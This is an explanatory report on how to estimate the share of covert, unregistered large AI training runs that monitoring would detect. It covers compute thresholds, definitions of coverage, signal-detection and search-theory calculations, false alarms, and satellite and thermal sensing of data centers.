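# Estimating how many unregistered large AI training runs monitoring would detect

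## Covert training runs, sensors and the meaning of coverage

In a training run, computers run an AI model over a large body of data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialized chips and lasts weeks or months. The European Union already requires some developers to report their largest runs, and several research groups have proposed international agreements that would license or forbid such runs. Such rules depend on someone finding the runs that developers do not report. A monitoring system's coverage is the share of these unreported runs that it would find. Coverage is hard to estimate, partly because few people have measured any part of it.

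### How large a run is

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is easy to confuse with a machine's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that the confusion appears even in official documents. A slow machine can complete a very large run if it has enough time.

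Take an invented cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip. A round figure for the speed of an H100 is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed, a fraction known as utilization. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

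and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With a tenth of the chips the same run takes ten times as long, about 289 days.

Two real models used less compute than the example run. Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the Austrian regulator RTR (cited in Digital Magazin), and the example cluster would finish that run in 11 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which the cluster would finish in a little over a day.

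### Registration thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text) is in force and presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Article 52 of the same text gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes that threshold or it becomes known that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training ends, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The example cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP during its third day, so the provider would have to notify the Commission by day 17 at the latest, with 12 days of training left.

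According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. The threshold may change, because the Commission describes it as "currently under review" in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

This is a duty to report, and the two articles do not set up a search for providers that fail to do so. The Commission may designate an unreported model if it "becomes aware" of it. The duty also applies only to providers that place a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include some internal uses (*General FAQ*). A developer that trains a model elsewhere and keeps it out of the EU does not have to report it.

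The international agreements exist only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that four specify a threshold. The strictest is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting work on superintelligence. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100e at 40% utilization would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the hardware limit helps enforce the ban. The other three proposals with thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

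| Total computation | Rule, proposal or example | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU notification duty; ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licensing (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The example run | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 9.5 months |

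The compute threshold determines how hard covert runs are to detect. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 1,000 H100e if its developer will wait 289 days, and a building that holds 1,000 chips is far less conspicuous than one that holds 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as thresholds fall, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail.

### Where a covert run can take place

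A covert run is a training run above a registration threshold that its developer has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. The developer may use a data center that the authorities do not know about, in which case monitors have to find the building or the chips in it. Or the developer may use a declared data center but leave the run out of its declarations, in which case monitors have to work out what the chips are doing.

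Two situations fall between hidden facilities and covert runs inside declared data centers. A developer might install an undeclared cluster inside an otherwise known data center, which Baker and colleagues group with the hidden facilities. Or it might declare the computation but describe it falsely, for instance as serving an existing model to customers. Baker and colleagues treat this separately, as a question of whether declarations are accurate. For an estimate of coverage, it still belongs with covert runs inside declared data centers, because the developer has not declared the training.

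Strong monitoring of declared data centers does not make up for weak monitoring of hidden ones. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator trying to avoid detection will pick the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system's chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part. If monitors would catch 90% of covert runs in declared data centers and 30% of those in hidden ones (invented figures), a well-informed developer would use a hidden one and face a 30% chance of detection. They add that this rule of thumb does not account for violations spread in small pieces over several routes, or for cases where the least visible route costs too much.

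Their remedy is redundancy. They describe six layers of verification, each a family of similar methods that could, if fully built, check both places on its own:

1. security features inside the AI chips
2. devices that tap the network traffic between chips
3. analog sensors, such as power meters, on the chips' servers
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews with staff
6. the work of national intelligence agencies

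The scheme uses satellite images and open-source research only as supplements, on the grounds that they are less robust. It covers only large-scale use, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Three thousand H100e running for three months perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the EU threshold. Runs just above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues could be too small for these layers to detect reliably.

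### The sensors

A sensor, here, is any source of evidence about covert runs, human or mechanical. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods that overlap in part with the six layers. Together the two lists come to this:

- Analysts search satellite and aerial images, in visible light and infrared, for the cooling equipment and heat of a data center.
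- Analysts look through electricity data for the patterns of consumption typical of large clusters.
- Customs officers and financial investigators trace shipments of AI chips and large payments for them.
- Inspectors at chip factories establish how many chips exist, a total that they can compare with the chips whose location is known.
- Tracking features in the chips report where each one is.
- Inspectors visit data centers to check their size and hardware.
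- Security features in the chips record what they compute, or send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose.
- Network taps and power meters in known data centers supply measurements from which analysts infer whether a cluster is training a model.
- Inspectors interview a developer's staff and go through its documents and code.
- Insiders report what they have seen.
- Intelligence agencies gather evidence from people, communications and computer networks.

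Detection methods differ in how much cooperation they need. Wasil and colleagues classify remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as methods a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. If a government refuses inspections, coverage depends on those five methods and on intelligence work.

### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of covert runs, or of the computation in them, that the whole monitoring system detects within a stated time. A coverage percentage means little without a definition of what is counted (runs, computation or sites), a minimum size, and a deadline for detection.

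A hypothetical year shows how much measured coverage depends on the definition used. Ten covert runs above 10²⁵ FLOP take place. Two match the example run, each using 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100e in its own undeclared data center. The other eight each use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100e for 58 days. Four of these share one declared data center, and the other four each have a small undeclared site. The monitors detect one large run on day 20 and the second six months after it finishes. Some time later, they learn of one small run in the declared data center. They never find the remaining seven.

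| What counts | Smallest size | Deadline | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Two years from the start | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Computation | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Two years from the start | 2.2 × 10²⁶ of 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 61% |
| Sites | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Two years from the start | 3 of 7, or 43% |
| Runs | 10²⁶ FLOP | Two years from the start | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| Runs | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Before the run ends | 1 of 10, or 10% |

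The same monitors, with the same three findings, score anywhere from 10% to 100%. The right row depends on what the authority wants to do with a detection. A discovery two years later may be enough to punish violators and so discourage others, but only the last row is useful for keeping the model from existing. Even that row overstates the system's performance, because by day 20 the cluster has already performed 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost seven times the EU threshold. Wasil and colleagues ask for warnings that are reliable and that arrive before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

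Two other percentages are easy to mistake for coverage. One is the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitors in the invented year raised 60 alarms to get their three findings, 5% of the alarms were correct, while coverage of runs was 30%. Had they raised a single alarm, the one on day 20, every alarm would have been correct and coverage would have been 10%. (The false-alarm rate is different again. If the 57 wrong alarms fell on 57 of 10,000 innocent sites, it was about 0.6%.)

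The other is the share of the world's data centers, or of the chips in them, that someone has mapped. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, has identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch's data, showed 96 of the largest sites in November 2026 and carries a warning that it does not list every data center. The 15% comes from cataloging large, visible facilities through public sources. Many of the other 85% of chips are presumably used for ordinary work in places nobody has tried to hide or map, and a developer could conduct a covert run at a site Epoch mapped long ago. So the figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on coverage.

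### The runs that nobody finds

The year in the example is invented, so its total of ten is known. A real authority would know only about the three runs it found. Its coverage would be 100% if there were no others, 30% if there were seven others and 3% if there were 97, and it couldn't tell which from the three cases alone. Finding no covert runs is just as ambiguous, because there may have been none or the system may have missed them all. Since nobody can count undetected runs, estimates of coverage have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often a sensor finds a data center whose location the testers already know.

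As of late November 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed a covert run of this kind. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because in most of the world a developer can keep a large run private without breaking any registration rule.

The nearest public case comes from a Bloomberg report, relayed in Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026), that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a large data center in Shanghai. These chips may not go to China without a US license. According to *Phát hiện chip tiên tiến Blackwell của Nvidia*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, the evidence came from documents filed with Chinese regulators, and it remains unclear how the chips entered the country. Reporters found restricted hardware through these filings, which is some evidence that open records can act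 as a sensor. The accounts do not establish that anyone trained a large model there.

No monitoring system built to find covert training runs is publicly known to be operating, though it is unclear what intelligence agencies can already do. The literature still consists mostly of designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 candidate mechanisms, including a group aimed at covert projects. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies in their scheme "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

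## How coverage is calculated from sensor performance

Analysts can estimate coverage from the performance of individual sensors. The calculation starts with one sensor observing one site, then extends to sites of different sizes, projects of different lengths and several sensors working at once. Other fields have used this mathematics for decades, but most of the inputs it needs for covert AI training do not exist, so every number below is invented unless the text names its source.

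### Signal, noise and the alarm threshold

Suppose a sensor measures the heat leaving a building. Buildings without a hidden data center give off varying amounts of heat, and this variation is the noise. A hidden data center adds heat, which is the signal. Analysts see only the total and have to choose the reading at which they raise an alarm.

*The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) poses the same problem for an observer who must decide whether a fluctuating voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where researchers soon extended it from electronics to human hearing.

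To put numbers on the heat sensor, measure each reading in standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average innocent building. Assume that the readings follow bell curves and that hidden data centers average 3.17 on this scale. For an alarm threshold t,

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

sensitivity = Φ(3.17 − t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Alarm threshold (standard deviations) | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Miss rate |
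|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 97% | 3% |
| 1.88 | 3% | 90% | 10% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| 2.88 | 0.2% | 61% | 39% |
| 3.54 | 0.02% | 36% | 64% |

Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.88 halves the miss rate and triples the false-alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. For a worthless sensor, the curve is a straight diagonal, because the sensor flags sites with unregistered runs as often as sites without them. Analysts can move along the curve just by changing the threshold, but to get a better curve they need a stronger signal or less noise.

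A sensitivity figure means little without its false-alarm rate, because a checker that flagged everything would catch every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models how people and software check for errors, therefore fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. In that model, the chance of a miss is Φ(a − b₀√I), where a is the threshold, b₀ is the size of the signal and I is the precision of the evidence, which rises as the noise falls.

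In the heat example, b₀√I is 3.17. The precisions of independent measurements add, so a second, equally good measurement of each building doubles I and raises b₀√I to 4.48. If analysts combine the two measurements before applying the threshold, the miss rate at 1% false alarms falls from 20% to about 2%.

Assuming bell curves is the weakest part of this calculation. At strict thresholds, the false-alarm rate depends on the most unusual innocent buildings, and a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can lie much further from the average than a bell curve would predict. An analyst claiming a false-alarm rate of 0.02% needs to count false alarms over many thousands of real buildings.

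### Detection as a function of size

A smaller data center gives off less heat. If half the size means half the signal, the 3.17 in the formula becomes 1.585, and sensitivity at 1% false alarms drops from 80% to 23%. Sensitivity is therefore a curve that rises with size. A convenient formula for such a curve, known as a detection function, is

p(S) = 1 / (1 + (S₅₀/S)ᵏ)

where S is the size of the site, S₅₀ is the size that the sensor detects half the time, and k determines how steeply the curve rises. With S₅₀ = 100 MW and k = 3, the sensor detects 11% of sites at 50 MW, 50% at 100 MW and 89% at 200 MW. The 90% detection range is about 208 MW. With k = 10 the same sensor would detect 0.1% of sites at 50 MW and 99.9% at 200 MW, so it would behave almost like a sharp cutoff.

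Both numbers have to come from trials on sites of several known sizes, because a single trial at 100 MW gives no information about k. The 100 MW value is only illustrative, and at least one real satellite classifier did much better on sites that nobody had deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size.

Applying the curve to training runs requires converting power into computing capacity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW. At that rate, the invented sensor's S₅₀ of 100 MW corresponds to 77,000 H100e, and the sensor would detect a cluster of 100,000 H100e about 69% of the time.

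The conversion between power and computing capacity changes as hardware improves. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. After two years at that pace, 100 MW would power about 197,000 H100e. An unchanged sensor that responds to power or heat would then miss half of the clusters with that much computing capacity.

### Averaging over the covert runs

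Coverage is the average of p(S) over the covert runs that exist. Suppose there are ten, all of the same duration, and one sensor monitors for them.

| Covert runs | Size of each | Probability of detection | Expected detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,000 H100e | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 50,000 H100e | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 200,000 H100e | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The expected number of detections is 3.0 out of 10, so coverage by count is 30%. Coverage by computation weights each run by its size. The runs use 410,000 H100e in total, of which the sensor would detect an expected 6,000 + 75,000 + 180,000 = 261,000, or 64%.

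The second percentage depends heavily on one run. The largest run accounts for 49% of the computation, so if the monitors miss it (a 10% chance), they cannot find more than 51% of the total. The expected coverage of 64% is an average over possible outcomes, and with so few runs, the coverage in any one year can be far from it.

Coverage by count is the detection probability averaged over all the runs. Putting the average run size into the detection function instead would give too high a figure here. The three probabilities in the table lie close to a curve with S₅₀ = 50,000 H100e and k = 1.5, which gives 43% for the average run of 41,000 H100e. Coverage by count is 30%, because most runs are much smaller than the average.

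If the same sensor faced nine runs of 10,000 H100e and one of 50,000, coverage by count would fall to 14%. A laboratory test can establish the detection function but not the sizes of covert runs, which depend on developers' choices.

### How long a project stays hidden

So far each site has had one chance of being detected. In practice monitors keep looking, and a project that lasts longer gives them more opportunities. The detection hazard, h, is the rate at which they discover a project that is still hidden. If h stays constant, the probability of discovery within time t is

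1 − e^(−ht)

The formula follows from dividing the time into n short intervals. The chance of discovery in each is about ht/n, so the chance of escaping discovery in all of them is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−ht) as the intervals get shorter.

Monitoring with a detection hazard of 0.5 a year finds 12% of three-month projects, 39% of one-year projects and 63% of two-year projects. The one-year figure is below 50% because the hazard applies at each moment only to the projects still hidden. A 29-day training run, with nothing before or after it, would have a 4% chance of discovery.

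The time t covers the whole project, including any construction before training. Suppose that a developer spends 18 months building a data center, at a hazard of 0.6 a year, and then three months training a model in it, at 0.4 a year. When the hazard changes over time, the product ht is replaced by the sum of hazard times duration for each phase. Here the sum is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the chance of discovery is 63%. If the developer already had a suitable building, only the training phase would count and the chance would be under 10%.

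Hazards also differ between projects, which lowers coverage. If half of the projects have a hazard of 0.9 a year and half have 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but monitors find only 51% within two years instead of 63%. They find most of the high-hazard projects early, so by the end of the second year about five in six of the projects still hidden are low-hazard, and the average hazard of the hidden projects has fallen to 0.23. An authority that extrapolated from its early detections would overestimate how many projects it would find later.

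### Where a hazard comes from

Search theory is one way to calculate a hazard from searchers' effort. Operations researchers in the US Navy developed it during the Second World War to find submarines. According to Kishi and Iida's 1971 survey of the field, B. O. Koopman edited the results into a report, *Search and Screening*, which was at first secret and reached few researchers. Rescue services later adopted the theory. According to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, it went into the first edition of the American National Search and Rescue Manual.

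Koopman's formula for a searcher who looks in random places is

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−C)

where C is the area that the searcher has effectively swept, divided by the whole area to be searched. The area swept is the length of the searcher's path times a "sweep width", which is the sensor's probability of detection added up over every distance to either side of the path. Search theorists call C "coverage", and a graph in the U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* plots detection probability against it. C measures effort and can exceed 1, so it is a different quantity from the coverage of a monitoring system.

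The formula is the hazard formula with C in place of ht. Suppose a country has 5,000 candidate sites and analysts study satellite images of 3,125 a year, chosen at random, repeats allowed, with a sensitivity of 80% each time. They effectively sweep 0.8 × 3,125 = 2,500 sites a year, half of the total, so the hazard is 0.5 a year.

Random search wastes effort on rechecking sites. If the same analysts worked through the list in order, they would find 50% of hidden sites in the first year instead of 39%, and 84% after two years instead of 63%. These figures assume that a second look at a site has the same 80% chance of detecting it as the first. But if the first look failed because the building has no visible cooling equipment, the second will probably fail too.

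Searchers must also be looking in the right place. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a simplified account of Koopman's work, splits the probability of success into the probability that the area searched contains the missing object and the probability of detecting the object if it is there. In its example, an area has a 75% chance of containing the object, and two searches of the area have a combined detection probability of 88%. The chance of success is 0.75 × 0.88 = 66%. More searches of the same area could raise this to at most 75%, because there is a 25% chance that the object is somewhere else.

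### Several sensors and their shared blind spots

The 88% in that illustration comes from two searches with detection probabilities of 60% and 70%. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, if the searches are independent. The same rule applies to any number of sensors: multiply the miss rates and subtract the result from one. Three sensors with sensitivities of 50%, 40% and 30% give

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 79%.

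Independence here means that when one sensor misses a project, the others are no more likely to miss it. This is a strong assumption for covert projects, because features that hide a project from one sensor often hide it from others. A small site, for example, gives off less heat, draws less power and employs fewer people who might talk.

Suppose that 30% of projects are invisible to all three sensors, but each sensor's sensitivity over all projects is the same as before. Their sensitivities on the visible 70% must then be higher, at 71%, 57% and 43%. If the sensors detect visible projects independently, together they find 93% of them, so total coverage is 0.93 × 0.7 = 65%.

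The blind spot lowers coverage from 79% to 65% and also limits the gain from more sensors. A fourth sensor with 50% sensitivity would raise coverage from 79% to about 90% if all the sensors were independent, but adding sensors that share the blind spot cannot raise coverage above 70%. A sensor that finds only 10% of projects, all of them inside the blind spot, would add 10 percentage points.

Baker and colleagues note that if developers could train models effectively on thousands of scattered consumer devices, this would undermine both the verification layers that depend on features inside AI chips and those that depend on equipment around them, because both focus on AI chips. Multiplying the miss rates of these layers would then wrongly treat them as independent chances of detection, even though they share this weakness.

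Testing each sensor separately cannot show how much their blind spots overlap. Three sensors with sensitivities of 50%, 40% and 30% could have a total coverage anywhere from 50% to 100%. It would be 50% if the two weaker sensors found only projects that the best one also finds, and could reach 100% if the sensors mostly found different projects. Narrowing that range requires testing all three on the same targets.

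One sensor can also raise the sensitivity of another. An informant's tip, for example, may lead satellite analysts to study a building they would have skipped. A model with fixed sensitivities leaves out this effect, so it may underestimate the coverage of a well-coordinated system.

### False alarms when covert sites are rare

At its threshold of 2.33, the heat sensor has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate. If it examines 5,000 sites, 5 of them covert, it flags on average 4 of the covert sites and about 50 of the 4,995 innocent ones. Only 4 of those 54 alarms, or about 7%, are correct.

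The general formula is Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are correct = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

where s is sensitivity, q is the false-alarm rate and π is the base rate, the share of sites that are covert (here 0.1%). When covert sites are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alarms only from 7% to 9%. To make half of the alarms correct at 80% sensitivity, the analysts would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.08%.

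In computer security, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch for break-ins, since nearly all activity on a network is innocent. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false-alarm rate such systems need may in some cases be too low to achieve.

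*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which deals with screening whole populations, uses the term "critical population size" for the number of people at which the expected number of false alerts reaches about one. For a false-alarm rate q, this is roughly 1/q. By the same rule, monitors with a 1% false-alarm rate can examine about 100 innocent sites before they should expect a false alarm. To examine 5,000 innocent sites and expect only one false alarm, they would need a rate of 0.02%, at which the heat sensor's sensitivity is 36%.

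The number of real candidates depends on the minimum size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hypothetical false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 3 to 13 false alarms in the first group and 100 to 300 in the second. Even the second group includes only buildings labeled as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a load of 0.1 MW does not stand out among ordinary mid-size commercial customers, which number in the millions. A lower registration threshold therefore adds innocent sites that monitors can confuse with covert ones, as well as making covert sites harder to detect.

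A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. If another independent sensor with the same performance checks the 54 flagged sites, it confirms on average 3.2 of the 4 covert ones and 0.5 of the 50 innocent ones. About 86% of the remaining alarms are correct, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 64%. Analysts could instead flag a site when either sensor raises an alarm. Sensitivity then rises to 96%, but false alarms nearly double, to about 99. The 79% for three independent sensors was calculated with this second rule, so a coverage estimate like that one should come with the combined false-alarm rate.

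False alarms can have shared causes, just as misses can. A cryptocurrency mine is hot and draws steady power all day, so it may set off both a heat sensor and a power monitor. For such sites, the second check removes far fewer than 99% of the false alarms.

### Limited capacity to follow up

An alarm leads to a detection only if someone investigates it. According to *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for network operators, since responding to every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

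Suppose that inspectors can visit 20 sites a year, choose at random among the flagged sites, and always recognize a covert data center when they visit one. At the threshold that produces 54 alarms, they visit 37% of the flagged sites and find 1.5 of the 5 covert ones on average. The sensor's sensitivity is 80%, but effective coverage is 30%. The same calculation for the other thresholds gives:

| False-alarm rate | Covert sites flagged (of 5) | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites visited | Effective coverage |
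|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 | 500 | 4% | 4% |
| 3% | 4.5 | 150 | 13% | 12% |
| 1% | 4.0 | 50 | 37% | 30% |
| 0.2% | 3.1 | 10 | 100% | 61% |
| 0.02% | 1.8 | 1 | 100% | 36% |

The most sensitive setting gives the worst coverage. The best threshold produces just as many alarms as inspectors can investigate in a year. Its false-alarm rate is about 0.33%, and its effective coverage is 68%. Inspectors can get the same coverage at any lower threshold if they rank the alarms by strength and investigate the 20 strongest. Ranking only works if the sensor reports the strength of each reading, and an informant's tip may not include one.

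Backlogs also cause delay. If 54 alarms arrive each year and inspectors visit 20 sites, the backlog grows by 34 a year. After two years, 68 sites are waiting, which is more than three years of work. A covert run at one of them may finish long before anyone visits. An estimate of how many runs are detected by a deadline has to count those runs as missed.

Monitors can avoid some site visits by re-examining data they already have. The U.S. Coast Guard distinguishes detecting an object from recognizing what it is. It gives the example of the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar detects ships as well as icebergs. The radar operators calculate each object's course and speed from overlapping passes, which lets them rule out ships without sighting them. Analysts looking for covert data centers could similarly use business records to rule out known smelters and mines.

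### What silence proves

If inspectors have followed up every alarm and found nothing, the probability that a covert project exists anyway depends on coverage and on how likely a project seemed beforehand (the prior probability).

Take a prior of 20% and a coverage of 80%, and imagine 100 countries in this position. Twenty of them have a covert project. The monitors find 16 of these projects and miss 4. The other 80 countries have none. The monitors therefore find nothing in 84 countries, and 4 of those have a project, or about 5%. As a formula,

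probability of a project after silence = P(1 − C) / (1 − PC)

where P is the prior and C is now the coverage of the monitoring system.

| Prior probability | After silence, 30% coverage | After silence, 80% coverage | After silence, 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |

This formula requires effective coverage. With the backlog described above, a sensor with 80% sensitivity gives an effective coverage of 30%, so a year without findings lowers a 20% prior only to 15%.

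A second year without a detection would reduce the 5% to about 1%, if the chance of detection were again 80% and independent of the first year. Blind spots limit how far the probability can fall. If 30% of projects are invisible to every sensor, no number of years without a detection can bring a 20% prior below about 7%, because the sensors would detect nothing whether or not an invisible project existed.

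When a search finds nothing, the target also becomes more likely to be in the places that monitors have searched least. In another example from *The Theory of Search*, an area has a 60% chance of containing the missing object, and a search with a 75% detection probability finds nothing. The guide gives 15% as the probability that remains in the area, but this doesn't exclude the 45% chance that the search would have succeeded. Given that the search failed, the probability is 15 ÷ 55, or 27%, and the probability that the object is elsewhere rises from 40% to 73%. Similarly, if a thorough satellite search finds no hidden data center, any covert run is more likely than before to be inside a declared one.

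The Coast Guard's guide also advises planners to review all their evidence when a search finds nothing despite a high calculated probability of success, because they may be looking in the wrong place. Rescuers often know that someone is missing, so they can infer from repeated failure that one of their assumptions is wrong. People monitoring AI training can't make the same inference, because there may be no covert run to find.

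The prior cannot come from the sensors either. If two governments agree that coverage is 80% but start from priors of 5% and 50%, their estimates fall to 1% and 17% when the sensors detect nothing. They may also disagree about how much remaining risk to accept. Something similar happened in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number of inspections. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, both sides' numbers were political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification.

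## Finding data centers by satellite, heat and electricity

A large data center uses a lot of power in one place and has to get rid of the heat. Optical images, thermal images and electricity records can each reveal this. Researchers have mostly used them on data centers whose locations they already knew, to learn how big a site is or when it started up. Coverage depends on how well these methods can find unlisted sites across a whole country, and there is much less evidence about that.

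### Optical images

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like aerial photographs. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 50 centimeters as the coarsest resolution at which analysts can identify a data center's main equipment. The small fans on some cooling units are clear only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters.

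Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Any may be missing from an image. In China, for example, substations are often inside a building. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as AI hardware increases the power used in each building.

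Optical images give no direct information about the chips inside a building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

Construction is easier to detect than operation. The Federation of American Scientists tracked construction of a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free 10-meter-resolution image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites shows the outline of the site on 14 October 2024, one day before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer said that the steel structures were complete, but sharper images show unfinished foundations that month and steelwork still nearing completion in August.

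By the Federation's figures, a typical data center takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Satellites therefore have many chances to photograph a new building before any training starts in it, but a project in an existing building gives them far fewer.

The time between usable images also limits what analysts can learn. Epoch's timeline for a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has one entry based on the site's appearance in October 2025 and the next in May 2026, almost seven months later. A 29-day training run could start and finish between them. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, fills such gaps with straight lines and warns that those values are interpolated.

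### Thermal images

Almost all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat. Thermal satellites measure the infrared radiation from roofs, cooling units and the ground, and analysts convert these measurements into temperatures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for sites that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run and are cooled constantly. Analysts would need several images from different times of day to check this.

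Piksel's *Surface Temperature Satellite Data* points out that Sentinel-2 has no thermal channel, so its free images, which work well for spotting construction, can't be used to detect heat. The American Landsat satellites do measure heat. CLIMAAX's *Hazard assessment for heatwaves based on satellite-derived data* gives their temperature maps a resolution of 15 to 30 meters, with a new image every 8 to 16 days, but the thermal sensor's own pixels are about 100 meters across.

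A 30-meter grid is coarse for a single building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square meters, which is roughly two pixels on that grid. A commercial thermal image with 3.5-meter pixels would cover the same building with about 160 pixels.

Thermal imaging has picked up some known data centers. The Pulitzer Center reports that 25 years of satellite images show an area of raised temperature around the Antel data center in Pando, Uruguay. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality team, examined Landsat images of a data center in Atlanta. Both started from a known address, and neither tested whether analysts could have picked out the building from the other warm buildings in the region.

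SatVu, which sells 3.5-meter thermal images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that it can detect a data center starting up days or weeks before the operator announces it. It gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate. It also says that its monitoring works regardless of weather, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that clouds block the infrared radiation thermal satellites measure. *ISLAND* (2023), a method for repairing Landsat temperature maps, was developed because clouds leave so few usable images.

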